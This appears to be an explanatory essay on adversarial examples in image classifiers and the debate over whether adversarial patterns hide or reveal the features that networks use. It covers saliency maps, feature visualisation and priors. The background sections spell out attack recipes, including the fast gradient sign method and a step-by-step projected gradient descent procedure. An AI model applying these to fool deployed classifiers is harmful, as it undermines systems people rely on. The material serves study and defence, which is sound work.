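# Do adversarial examples obstruct or expose the features that image classifiers use?

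## Background: adversarial examples, explanation methods and the two views

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gives a wrong answer. The best-known cases come from image recognition, where a neural network may label only one of two panda pictures "panda" even though they look identical to people. Researchers first described the effect in deep networks in 2013, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) looks back on the decade of attacks, defences and attempted explanations that followed.

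Explanation methods try to show what image classifiers respond to, often by producing pictures. These pictures tend to be full of noise-like patterns that look much like adversarial perturbations, the small changes that turn an ordinary image into an adversarial one. The two look alike because attacks and explanation methods both start from the gradient of the network's output with respect to the pixels. Some researchers think the patterns make it harder to find out what a network detects, while others think they are part of what it detects.

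### From pixels to class scores

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 brightness values, one per pixel, and a colour photograph has three values per pixel. The network passes the list through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and, in most image networks, replaces a negative result with zero. Most of this research concerns convolutional networks, which apply the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. The neurons that share these weights form a channel, which responds to one pattern wherever it appears.

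The last layer produces one number for each class, called the class score or logit. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Suppose a network with three classes gives an image scores of 2 for panda, 1 for gibbon and 0 for ostrich. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent, so the network classifies the image as a panda.

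A loss function measures how far the network's probabilities are from the correct label. Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps to reduce the average loss over many labelled images. The weights then stay fixed, and people who attack or explain the network work with the image instead.

### The gradient and the adversarial example

The partial derivative of the panda score with respect to one pixel value is the ratio of the change in the score to a tiny change in that value, with all other pixel values held fixed. The gradient is the list of these derivatives for every pixel value in the image. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the full list in a single backward pass through the network, without testing the pixels one by one. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) notes that researchers often call the analysis of this gradient "sensitivity analysis" or "saliency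 analysis". The gradient is local, meaning that it gives the effect of very small changes to this particular image. Larger changes may affect the score quite differently.

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They chose a target label and searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it that label. With changes that people could hardly see, they got AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, to label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich". Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained from scratch on separate data. The direction of a change matters much more than its size. On MNIST, a network still classified 51 per cent of the digits correctly after the team added random noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, whereas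 adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large brought its accuracy to zero.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple account of why small changes can do so much, along with a cheap way to find them. In a linear model the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If an attacker shifts every value by a small amount ε, each in whichever direction helps, the score moves by ε times the average size of a weight times the number of values. No single pixel changes by more than ε, but the sum grows with the number of pixels. For an image of 150,000 values and an ε of 0.007, the total shift is about 1,050 times the average weight. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same trick to work, and proposed the fast gradient sign method:

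x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

The method made the GoogLeNet network classify an image of a panda as a gibbon. It used an ε of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

Projected gradient descent is the many-step version, and it became the standard attack after Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it. The attacker first fixes a size limit, most simply the rule that no pixel value may move more than ε from the original. The procedure then runs as follows:

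1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull any value that has gone past the limit back to it (the "projection").
5. Repeat from step 2.

An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer lowers the loss for that answer instead of raising the loss for the right one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry's team used seven steps of size 2 with a limit of 8, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Seven steps could change a pixel value by 14, so the projection is needed to keep the change within the limit. The team also restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They therefore conjectured that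 no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

Adversarial training repeatedly attacks the current network, replacing the training images with adversarial versions, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those versions. Formally, it seeks the weights θ that minimise the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where L is the loss, x the original image, y the correct label, and the maximum is over every change δ within the size limit. A network trained this way is called a *robust network*, and one trained only for accuracy on unaltered images is called a *standard network*. The strength of the attack used in training matters. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained against the one-step method at larger limits resisted that method but still failed against projected gradient descent. Their larger CIFAR-10 network was 95.2 per cent accurate on unaltered images after standard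 training, but 87.3 per cent after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network was also only partly robust, with accuracy falling to 45.8 per cent under a 20-step attack.

### Two ways of picturing what a network responds to

A saliency map scores each pixel of an image by its importance to one prediction. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives a simple method for computing one. It starts from the linear case, where the size of a pixel's weight measures its influence on the score. A deep network isn't linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image, and that function's weights are the entries of the gradient. The method therefore computes the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels, takes the absolute values, and displays the largest of the three colour values at each pixel as brightness. The brightest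 pixels are those where a small change would affect the score most.

Simonyan and his co-authors expected such pixels to lie on the object, and to a fair extent they did. The team used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition. Their network was trained without any boxes, and their entry made errors on 46.4 per cent of the test images. The winning entry, which was trained on object locations, had an error rate of 29.9 per cent.

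The saliency map is computed much like the perturbation in the fast gradient sign method. The map uses the gradient of the class score and the attack uses the gradient of the loss, but these are closely related. The main difference is that the attack keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, while the map keeps only its size.

Feature visualisation uses optimisation to build an image that activates a chosen part of the network as strongly as possible, rather than analysing an individual photograph. The target may be a neuron, a channel or the score of a class. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes the basic version, which keeps the network's weights fixed and starts from random noise. It computes the gradient of the chosen activation with respect to the pixels, changes the image slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats.

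The choice between optimising a class's score and its probability affects the resulting image. In the three-class example above, lowering the gibbon and ostrich scores by 2 each raises the panda probability from 67 to 94 per cent without changing the panda score. Optimising the probability can therefore work by making the image look less like the other classes. Simonyan's team optimised the score for this reason. Olah and his co-authors also got better images from scores, though they acknowledged that the reason might instead be that softmax makes the optimisation harder.

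Class visualisation differs from projected gradient descent aimed at a chosen class in two main ways. It starts from noise rather than a photograph, and it is not required to stay close to its starting point. Most published versions do restrain the image in some other way, using what researchers call a *prior* or *regulariser*, a constraint or penalty that pushes an explanation towards natural or smooth images. Even Simonyan's early class images used a mild one, a penalty on large pixel values.

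### Mechanistic interpretability

Saliency maps and feature visualisations are post-hoc methods, which researchers apply to a finished network to get a picture of what drives an output. Mechanistic interpretability also mostly studies finished networks, but *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes its goal, identifying the internal computations that produce an output, from finding which pixels or neurons correlate with that output.

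Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, set out the programme for image classifiers. They proposed that networks consist of features, which they define as directions in a layer's activation space (often a single neuron), and that weights connect these features into circuits that implement recognisable algorithms. Their leading example is a family of neurons in the network InceptionV1 that respond to curves, each at its own orientation. They found that the weights from a simpler curve detector in an earlier layer to one of these neurons are strongly positive along the shape of the curve. A saliency map cannot show how one part of the network computes its response from another in this way.

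The two kinds of work share some tools. Olah's team gave seven arguments that the curve detectors really detect curves, starting with feature visualisation. An image optimised to activate such a neuron reliably shows curves, and the link is causal because the optimiser put everything in the image there to raise the activation. The other six arguments included checking which real photographs activate the neuron and setting the weights of a replacement circuit by hand. Some neurons did not fit a single description, including one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The team attributed this to *superposition*, the packing of more features into a layer than it has neurons. The history of the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces modern mechanistic interpretability back to the feature visualisation studies and the circuits work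 that grew out of them, before attention moved to language models. The dispute over whether feature visualisations can be trusted therefore concerns one of the field's first tools.

### Two founding texts

The disagreement goes back to a practical problem with feature visualization. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert reported in 2017 that optimising an image to activate a neuron does not really work without a prior. It produces an image full of noise and meaningless fine-grained patterns to which the network responds strongly. Under the heading "The Enemy of Feature Visualization", they judged these patterns to be closely related to adversarial examples. They wrote that if the optimisation runs long enough, some of what the neuron actually detects tends to appear as well, but the noise dominates. They traced part of the noise to the network's design, particularly layers that shrink the image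 by skipping or pooling positions, which create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. They said they did not fully understand the rest.

They recommended using priors. They found the adversarial patterns interesting, but wrote that to understand how models work in real life, "we need to somehow move past them". This is the *barrier view*: adversarial patterns obstruct the search for the features that a network detects in natural images. They also warned that with a strong prior learned from real photographs, it may be unclear which parts of the picture came from the network and which from the prior.

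Two years later, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) took the opposite view in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. The paper is about the cause of adversarial examples and mentions explanation methods only in a few sentences at the beginning and end. They argued that standard training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use any pattern that predicts the label, and training does not favor a tail or a pair of ears over a faint texture that predicts equally well. Some of these patterns are *non-robust features*, which predict the label on natural images, but a small perturbation can reverse their correlation with the label. On this account, an adversarial attack works by changing patterns that help the network classify natural images correctly. The paper allows that some adversarial examples may arise in other ways.

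Ilyas and his co-authors concluded from this that methods which impose priors to make their explanations readable "actually hide features" that are predictive for standard models. This is the *hiding view*. In first stating it, they criticized specific works, citing three that include the 2017 article by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. They also argued that as long as models rely on non-robust features, nobody should expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. They wanted to build human priors into the network's training instead.

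The two camps were in contact from the start. The 2019 paper thanks Chris Olah, among others, for helping to replicate, extend and discuss its experiments. The two texts agree on what patterns an unrestrained search on a standard network finds, but differ over whether such patterns occur in ordinary photographs. The 2017 article describes them as ways of activating neurons "that don't occur in real life". Ilyas and colleagues say that ordinary photographs contain brittle patterns of the same kind, and that standard networks use them to get the right answer.

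## What it means for a network to use a feature

Experiments can address this disagreement only once it is clear what "feature" and "use" mean, and researchers apply both words to several different things.

### Three meanings of "feature"

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, even if no network computes it and no person understands it. How furry an image looks is a feature, and so is the brightness of one pixel or a weighted sum of all the pixels. When they study a particular network, they take its features to be the activations in the layer just before the class scores, because each class score is a weighted sum of those activations.

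In mechanistic interpretability, where a feature is usually a direction in activation space, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the activations of a layer as the sum

x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

where Wᵢ is the direction that belongs to feature i and xᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. The features themselves can be complicated, nonlinear functions of the image. Only the step from features to activations is a simple sum. Usage varies even within this field. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions, elements of a learned dictionary and nodes of a circuit among the things that researchers call features. What they share is that a researcher can intervene on them inside the network. Barez and colleagues ask for two things: the feature's activation must predict a concept, and it must also matter causally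 to that concept. They warn that a direction which passes both tests may be only one of several ways in which the network represents the concept.

Other researchers reserve the word "feature" for patterns that people can name. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) defines a feature as a human-interpretable property of the input that the activations encode, such as "has four legs" for the word "dog". Elhage's team found this definition too narrow, since a network that predicts how proteins fold might rely on a chemical structure that nobody yet understands. They thought "any function of the input" was too broad, because "cat plus car" would then be as good a feature as "cat". They tentatively defined features as properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this definition is slightly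 circular.

The choice of meaning matters for the patterns in dispute. A faint texture can be a function of the image, and a network can have a direction for it, even if nobody can name it. When Ilyas and his co-authors write that priors hide features, they mean functions of the image that predict the label. Someone who looks at a feature visualisation usually hopes to recognise something. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) cites Freiesleben's definition of when part of a network represents a human concept: the part is active when the concept is present in the input, and manipulating the part changes the concept's role in the prediction. Nobody can apply that test to a texture for which people have no concept.

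### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The formal definitions come from Ilyas and colleagues, who state them for two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1. They first shift and scale every feature f so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over natural images. A feature is then *ρ-useful*, for some ρ above zero, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

Here E is the average over natural images x and their labels. The product y · f(x) is positive whenever the feature has the same sign as the label, so the average measures how well the feature tracks the label. A feature that always equals the label scores 1 and an irrelevant one scores 0. If a feature tends to have the opposite sign from the label, its negative is useful instead.

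A useful feature is also *γ-robustly useful*, for some γ above zero, if

E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

where the minimum is over every change δ that the attacker may make. The attacker alters each image in the most damaging way before anyone measures the feature, and the feature must still track the label on average.

A *useful, non-robust feature* is ρ-useful for some ρ > 0 but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. Under the worst allowed changes to the input, its average correlation with the correct label drops below zero, so the feature tends to indicate the wrong class.

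Whether a feature is robust depends on how large a change the attacker may make, and whether it is useful depends on the data, so *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (2024) measures usefulness separately for each set of images. Neither definition involves human perception. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), which adapts the definitions to medical images with several classes, treats the noise-like look of non-robust features as a side effect of their brittleness.

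The usefulness formulas also leave out the network, so Ilyas and his co-authors assume that standard training will use any useful feature. They later qualified this assumption in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), a reply to comments on their paper published in the online journal *Distill*. They wrote that some models may not learn a non-robust feature even if it predicts well, and that some architectures may be unable to learn it.

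### Sensitivity, reliance and availability

"The network uses this pattern" can mean at least two things, and people often confuse both with a third claim that is only about the data.

*Sensitivity* is how much the output would change if the input changed in a given direction. One can measure it by perturbing the image in that direction and recording how much the score changes. For very small changes, the gradient gives the sensitivity.

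*Reliance* is how much the network's answers on natural images depend on a given pattern. Ablation tests this by removing the pattern from natural images, for instance by setting it to its average value, and counting how many correct answers the network loses.

A pattern is *available* in the data if it predicts the label, whether or not a particular network responds to it. The test is to train a new model on that pattern alone and measure its accuracy on natural images outside its training set.

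Engstrom and colleagues distinguish a classifier's sensitivity to a quantity from its reliance on it. They describe an imaginary classifier that puts a large weight on a quantity that doesn't help it classify natural images. An attacker can get whichever answer he likes by slightly raising or lowering that quantity, yet it contributes nothing to the classifier's correct answers.

### An example with 10,000 faint pixels

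A small calculation shows how far apart the three properties can be. It extends a model from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Each image has 10,000 faint pixels, x₁ to x₁₀₀₀₀, and each pixel has a fixed sign sᵢ, +1 or −1, chosen at random once and for all. The product sᵢ · xᵢ varies from image to image as independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1, but its mean is 0.03 times the label. One more pixel, z, is 0 in every natural image. The network's score is

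score = average of all sᵢ · xᵢ + z

and it answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative.

Guessing the label from the sign of one faint pixel is right only 51.2 per cent of the time. Averaging 10,000 of these pixels reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.01, while the mean stays at 0.03 times the label. The network is then wrong only when the noise exceeds three standard deviations in the wrong direction, so its accuracy is about 99.9 per cent.

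An attacker can shift every faint pixel by 0.06 against the label, which moves their average from 0.03 to −0.03 times the label and reduces accuracy to about 0.1 per cent. Shifting z alone by 0.06 changes the score by the same amount and reduces accuracy equally. The average of the faint pixels, once scaled to variance 1, has a correlation of 0.95 with the label. The first attack changes this to −0.95, so the average is a useful, non-robust feature under the formal definitions. If the attacker could shift each pixel by only 0.02, the correlation would stay positive at 0.32 and the same feature would count as robust.

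The model by Tsipras and his co-authors also contains a plainly visible pixel, here called w, that equals the label in 95 per cent of images and its opposite in the rest. Suppose the network gives w a weight of zero. The three tests then give a different pattern of results for each part of the image:

| Part of the image | Network's accuracy after a shift of 0.06 against the label | Network's accuracy after ablation | Accuracy of a new model trained on this part alone |
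|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pixels (weight 0.0001 each) | 0.1% | 50% (chance) | 99.9% |
| z (weight 1) | 0.1% | 99.9% | 50% (chance) |
| w (weight 0) | 99.9% | 99.9% | 95% |

The network is sensitive to z but doesn't rely on it, and w is available but the network gives it no weight. Only the faint pixels pass all three tests. In a linear score like this one, a pattern's contribution on natural images is its weight multiplied by how far it moves with the label. This is 1 × 0 = 0 for z and 0 × 0.9 = 0 for w. For the faint pixels it is 10,000 × 0.0001 × 0.03 = 0.03, which is the whole signal.

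Ablation can mislead if it removes too little at a time. Setting any single faint pixel to zero has no noticeable effect, and the network is still right 98.3 per cent of the time even with half of them set to zero. A researcher who tested the pixels one by one would wrongly conclude that the network relied on none of them.

It may seem odd that a trained network would have a large weight on a pixel that is always 0. Training has no reason to put the weight there, but it has no means of removing it either. The size of each adjustment to a weight is proportional to the input that the weight multiplies, and that input is zero, so the weight keeps its random starting value. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a general version of this. They considered images with d values whose variation leaves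 ℓ directions entirely unused, and a network with m hidden neurons of which k are active for a given image. With high probability, the part of the gradient that lies along the unused directions has a length of at least

√(kℓ / 2md)

If half the neurons are active and half the directions unused, this is about 0.35. When the unused directions far outnumber the neurons, a small change along them is enough to reverse the network's classification, and the same change works on many images. Starting from smaller weights, or penalising large ones during training, reduces the effect. The proof covers two-layer networks in which only the first layer is trained, and it assumes that the data do not vary at all in some directions. Real images nearly meet this condition. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 dimensions hold 95 per cent of the variance, and the rest hold the other 5 per cent.

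### What explanation methods would draw

The gradient of the score has magnitude 0.0001 at each faint pixel and 1 at z, so a saliency map made from it would show one dot 10,000 times brighter than anything else.

Feature visualisation does no better if it climbs the gradient under a fixed L2 limit, which caps the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes. With a limit of 1, the best image has 0.99995 on z and 0.0001 on each faint pixel. This limit favours z because small changes to many pixels add up to a large L2 length. Shifting all the faint pixels by 0.06 gives a length of 6, whereas shifting z by 0.06 raises the score just as much with a length of only 0.06. If the limit applied to each pixel separately, z and every faint pixel would change by the same amount, and the two routes would contribute equally to the score. The result of an unrestrained search therefore depends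 partly on how the researcher measures the size of a change.

Now suppose the researcher adds a smoothness prior, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. A strong prior removes the isolated dot and also the faint pattern, because the pattern's signs are random and so differ between neighbouring pixels half the time.

The barrier view is right about z. The dot dominates the unrestrained image but plays no part in how the network classifies natural images, so it obscures what the network detects in them. The hiding view is right about the faint pixels, because the network relies only on them and the prior that removes the dot removes them too. Without a prior, the image shows almost nothing but z, and with a strong prior it is almost blank, so neither image would give a researcher the correct account. The experiments have to determine how much of the noise in explanations of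 real networks resembles z and how much resembles the faint pixels, because this example can't.

Better training could not remove the reliance on faint pixels without lowering accuracy on unaltered images. In the model by Tsipras and colleagues, which has w but no z, any classifier that is right on 99 per cent of unaltered images is right on at most 19 per cent once an attacker can shift each pixel by twice its mean. A classifier that uses only w resists this attack but is right on at most 95 per cent of images.

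### The dispute over the definition

Two of the comments in *Distill* attacked the formal definition. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) called it vacuous because it gives every set of images non-robust features, so finding them in a particular set tells us nothing about that set. For every robust feature, there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data. In the 10,000-pixel example, one such feature is w + 100z, where w is the robust feature. On natural images z is 0, so the two functions are equal and predict the label equally well. But a shift of 0.06 in z moves the new function by 6, which is enough to reverse it for every image, so the definition classes it as useful and non-robust. Nothing in the images distinguishes the two functions. The difference lies in which functions a classifier computes, and Nakkiran objected that the definition depends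 heavily on this.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, reached a similar conclusion by trying to build such features. He restricted himself to linear features, weighted sums of pixels with weights a, for which the robust usefulness splits into two terms:

E[min y · f(x + δ)] = E[y · f(x)] − ε · ‖a‖\* / ‖a‖_Σ

The first term on the right is the ordinary correlation with the label. The second is the furthest an attacker with size limit ε can move the feature after it is scaled to variance 1. (The norm ‖a‖\* depends on how the limit is measured, and ‖a‖_Σ is the standard deviation of the unscaled sum.) For the average of the faint pixels, the terms are 0.95 and 1.90, and their difference is the −0.95 found above.

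Goh applied this to the frogs and trucks in CIFAR-10, using the main directions in which those images vary as his features. None of them was both useful and non-robust, and the fine-grained ones tended to be neither very useful nor very robust. But he found two ways to combine them into useful non-robust features. One was to add up many brittle, nearly useless features, each with the sign that matches the label, as in the faint-pixel example. He thought this was closest to what Ilyas and his co-authors had in mind.

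The other way was to blend a robust, useful feature with a brittle, useless one. Researchers call the result a "contaminated" feature. Suppose another pixel, u, varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.001 and is unrelated to the label. An equal blend of w and 1,000u correlates with the label at 0.64, and shifting u by 0.002 is enough to make that correlation negative. Under the definition, the blend is a useful, non-robust feature, although all its usefulness comes from w and nearly all its brittleness from u. Nakkiran's twins are the extreme case, in which the useless part never varies in the data.

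If the features in standard networks were all contaminated in this way, the hiding view would be much weaker, because a prior that removed the brittle part would leave the predictive part intact. Ilyas and his co-authors accepted that their definition allows such cases. They wrote in the conference version that their framework does not capture non-robust features exactly as people intuitively think of them, but argued that their experiments show more than the definition does. In one, they attacked each training image towards a fixed wrong class, relabelled it as that class, and found that new models trained on these images could still classify ordinary ones.

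Engstrom and colleagues explain why contaminated features could not produce this result. An attack on the blend of w and u would change u to match the new label, while w, which is robust, would still match the old one. A new model would learn that w indicates the opposite of the true class, and because u is only noise on ordinary images, the model would do worse than chance. An attack through z would not produce the result either, because a new model would learn to rely on a pixel that is always 0 in natural images. An attack through the faint pixels, however, shifts them by 0.06, which gives them exactly the values they would have in a natural image of the new class. The new model therefore learns the correct signs and reaches 99.9 per cent accuracy on unaltered images.

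The reply makes a persuasive case that at least some of what the attack changed must predict the label in its own right. It does not show that every adversarial example works this way, and Engstrom and his co-authors expressly declined to claim that. The reply also leaves the definition unchanged. Goh called finding a definition that separates the two constructions an open problem, and Ilyas and his co-authors agreed that a more comprehensive definition was an important goal for future research.

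Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, keep the formulas but add a test of whether an attack has changed anything predictive. They train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and average their outputs. If the altered image moves that average about as far as a real change of class would, the attack has changed features of the data. If the average hardly moves, they call the altered image an *adversarial bug*, a weakness of one particular set of weights. The 10,000-pixel example suggests why this should work. Every copy would learn the same signs for the faint pixels, but each would keep its own random weight on z, and those weights would largely cancel in the average. On CIFAR-10, a sizeable share of the successful attacks on a standard network were bugs when the changes were very small, but most successful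 attacks altered predictive features when the changes were larger. Crawford's team expect real cases to lie on a continuum between the two. The test assumes that separately trained copies learn much the same thing, so it deliberately relies on a family of classifiers, a dependence Nakkiran objected to.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue for a stricter standard, under which a useful feature should help under several training methods, including those that learn from images without labels. They score each kind of feature by its worst result. On CIFAR-10, images built to contain only robust features gave at worst 79 per cent of the accuracy that ordinary images gave. For non-robust features, the figure was 31 per cent. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. That is a reason to doubt that such features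 capture anything essential about frogs or trucks, but it has little bearing on what a given classifier relies on. A network trained with labels could depend entirely on non-robust features even if no other training method picked them up.

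## The case that adversarial patterns obstruct the search for features

The barrier view rests on an argument with three premises. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did not number them, but all three are in *Feature Visualization*:

1. When nothing constrains it, gradient ascent on a standard network produces images dominated by high-frequency patterns, in which brightness or colour changes sharply from one pixel to the next.
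2. The search procedure or the network's architecture creates these patterns, and they play no part in how the network processes natural images.
3. A suitable prior removes the patterns and leaves what the unit (the neuron, channel or class score under study) detects.

If the premises hold, an image made with a prior is a better guide to the unit than an image made without one.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. Olah's team got noise even when they tuned the step size carefully. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tried the search on a standard ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. They altered a photograph to raise the score of another class, and allowed large changes. The photograph turned grainy but did not resemble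 the other class. The argument therefore depends on the second and third premises.

### How a network's layers pattern the gradient

Olah's team blamed part of the noise on the layers that shrink the image. A strided convolution shrinks it by moving a grid of weights two or more pixels at a time instead of one, and pooling shrinks it by replacing each small block of values with a single value.

In a small example from *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024), a 2 × 2 grid with the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 moves across a 16 × 16 image in steps of two pixels. Each pixel is multiplied by only one of the four weights, so the gradient of the summed output is 1 at three pixels of every 2 × 2 block and −1 at the fourth, which makes a regular grid of dots. If the weights moved one pixel at a time, every pixel away from the border would be multiplied by all four weights, and the pattern would disappear because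 each of those pixels would have the same gradient, 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2.

Gradient ascent copies the pattern into the image by brightening three pixels of each block and darkening the fourth. Natural images rarely look like that, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Suppose all four pixels in a block have the value v, so that the output is 2v. The weights are the sum of a uniform part, 0.5 at each position, and a remainder of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5. The uniform part produces the whole output, yet the remainder makes up three quarters of the gradient's squared length. Most of what ascent adds to the image is therefore irrelevant to how the layer responds to a smooth patch, as the second premise describes. The premise holds here only as far as natural images are smooth at the scale of a block, because the remainder does affect the output at an edge or on a fine texture.

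*Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out a more extreme case in ResNet34 and ResNet50, which contain convolutions with a 1 × 1 grid and steps of two. These layers skip three quarters of the positions and pass no gradient back to them. *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (2020) traces the general problem to the backward pass. Backpropagation through a strided convolution amounts to a transposed convolution, which image generators use to enlarge pictures. According to *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, this operation easily produces artefacts even when the designer chooses the grid size carefully.

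Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each block, so the backward pass sends the whole gradient to that value's position, whereas average pooling spreads it evenly across the block. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured the difference in a ResNet50. The share of high frequencies in the gradient jumped at each max-pooling layer and was much lower in a version with average pooling. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, which is good evidence that some of the pattern comes from the architecture rather than from training. They found the same in VGG16, an older convolutional network.

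Style transfer, which optimises a picture until its activations match the texture of a painting, also depends on the architecture. *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer* reports that VGG networks transfer style better than ResNets, even with random weights.

Muzellec's team then tested whether the high frequencies in the gradient carry information. They used the gradient without its high frequencies to predict how small changes to an image would affect the classifier's output, then compared the predictions with the actual outputs. The error was very close to that of the full gradient. It was larger when they replaced the gradient with zeros, a shuffled copy or random noise. They concluded that the high-frequency part is uninformative and can count as noise.

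This is some of the best evidence for the second premise, but it concerns sensitivity rather than reliance. In the example with 10,000 faint pixels, suppose someone removes the faint pixels from the gradient and uses the rest to predict the effect of small random changes to the image. The predictions stay almost as accurate, even though the network relies only on the faint pixels, because random changes to those pixels mostly cancel out and together move the score only about a hundredth as much as a change to z does.

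### Penalties, random transformations and learned priors

Olah and his co-authors order the possible methods by the strength of the prior, from optimisation with no prior to a search through real photographs for those that activate the unit. Three families of priors fall in between.

The first family penalises high frequencies. The search no longer maximises the activation a(x) of the image x, but

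a(x) − λ · R(x)

where R(x) measures how unnatural the image is and λ sets how much that counts. In a total-variation penalty, R adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image after every step works in much the same way, since it is equivalent to a penalty that grows with frequency. Both methods also suppress sharp edges, which many units really do detect. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image but preserves its edges, does slightly better.

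Methods in the second family randomly shift, rotate or rescale the image a little before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. In the 2 × 2 example, single-pixel shifts remove the dots completely, because each pixel's gradient, averaged over the four possible alignments, is the mean of 1, 1, 1 and −1, which is 0.5.

Transformations may also remove patterns that the network has learned. In *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, a comment on the paper by Ilyas and his colleagues, Nakano (2019) suggested that transformations weaken or destroy non-robust features, so the optimiser can no longer manipulate them reliably and has to use robust ones. If he is right, a clean image doesn't show that the noise was only an artefact of strides and pooling.

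The third family of methods uses a learned model of natural images. One version trains a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic picture. The search then adjusts those numbers instead of the pixels, so it can only produce pictures the generator can make. Another version uses a model that estimates how probable an image is, and raises this probability along with the activation. Olah's team judged this family's images the most photorealistic, but their warning about strong priors applies to it.

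### Preconditioning

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made most of their own images with another technique, *preconditioning*, which changes the gradient instead of penalising the image. It uses the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of regular wave patterns, from very coarse to very fine. In natural photographs the coarse waves are much stronger than the fine ones. The procedure is as follows:

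1. Write the image as a sum of waves.
2. Rescale the waves so that, in a typical photograph, all frequencies would have equal energy.
3. Compute the gradient with respect to the rescaled strengths and take a step.
4. Convert the result back into pixels.

The rescaling makes coarse patterns grow quickly and fine ones slowly. Olah's team treated colour similarly, measuring how strongly the colour channels vary together in the training photographs and removing that correlation before each step.

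Preconditioning does not move the maxima of the activation. If no small change to the pixels can raise the activation, no small change to the rescaled waves can raise it either. But an activation may have many local maxima, and changing how fast the search moves in each direction can change which one it reaches.

The way one measures the size of a change also matters, as in the 10,000-pixel example. Olah's team compared several measures and found that the one based on rescaled waves reduced high frequencies, while capping the change to any single pixel, as the fast gradient sign method does, increased them.

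### Fixed magnitudes and free phases

The Fourier method worked well on the networks of 2017 but less well on later ones. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) applied it to a vision transformer, a newer type of network that does not rely on convolutions. The resulting images had far more high-frequency energy than ImageNet photographs. The researchers did not see this in older networks such as VGG. Their explanation is that in very deep networks the rescaling no longer suppresses the fine patterns, however many random transformations one adds.

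Their alternative, MACO, fixes each wave's magnitude (its strength) at the average over a collection of natural images. Gradient ascent changes only the phase (the wave's position), because people recognise objects mainly by phase. The image can therefore never have more fine detail than an average photograph, although the detail may be in unnatural places. Each step also uses a random crop, covering a quarter of the image on average, with a little random noise added.

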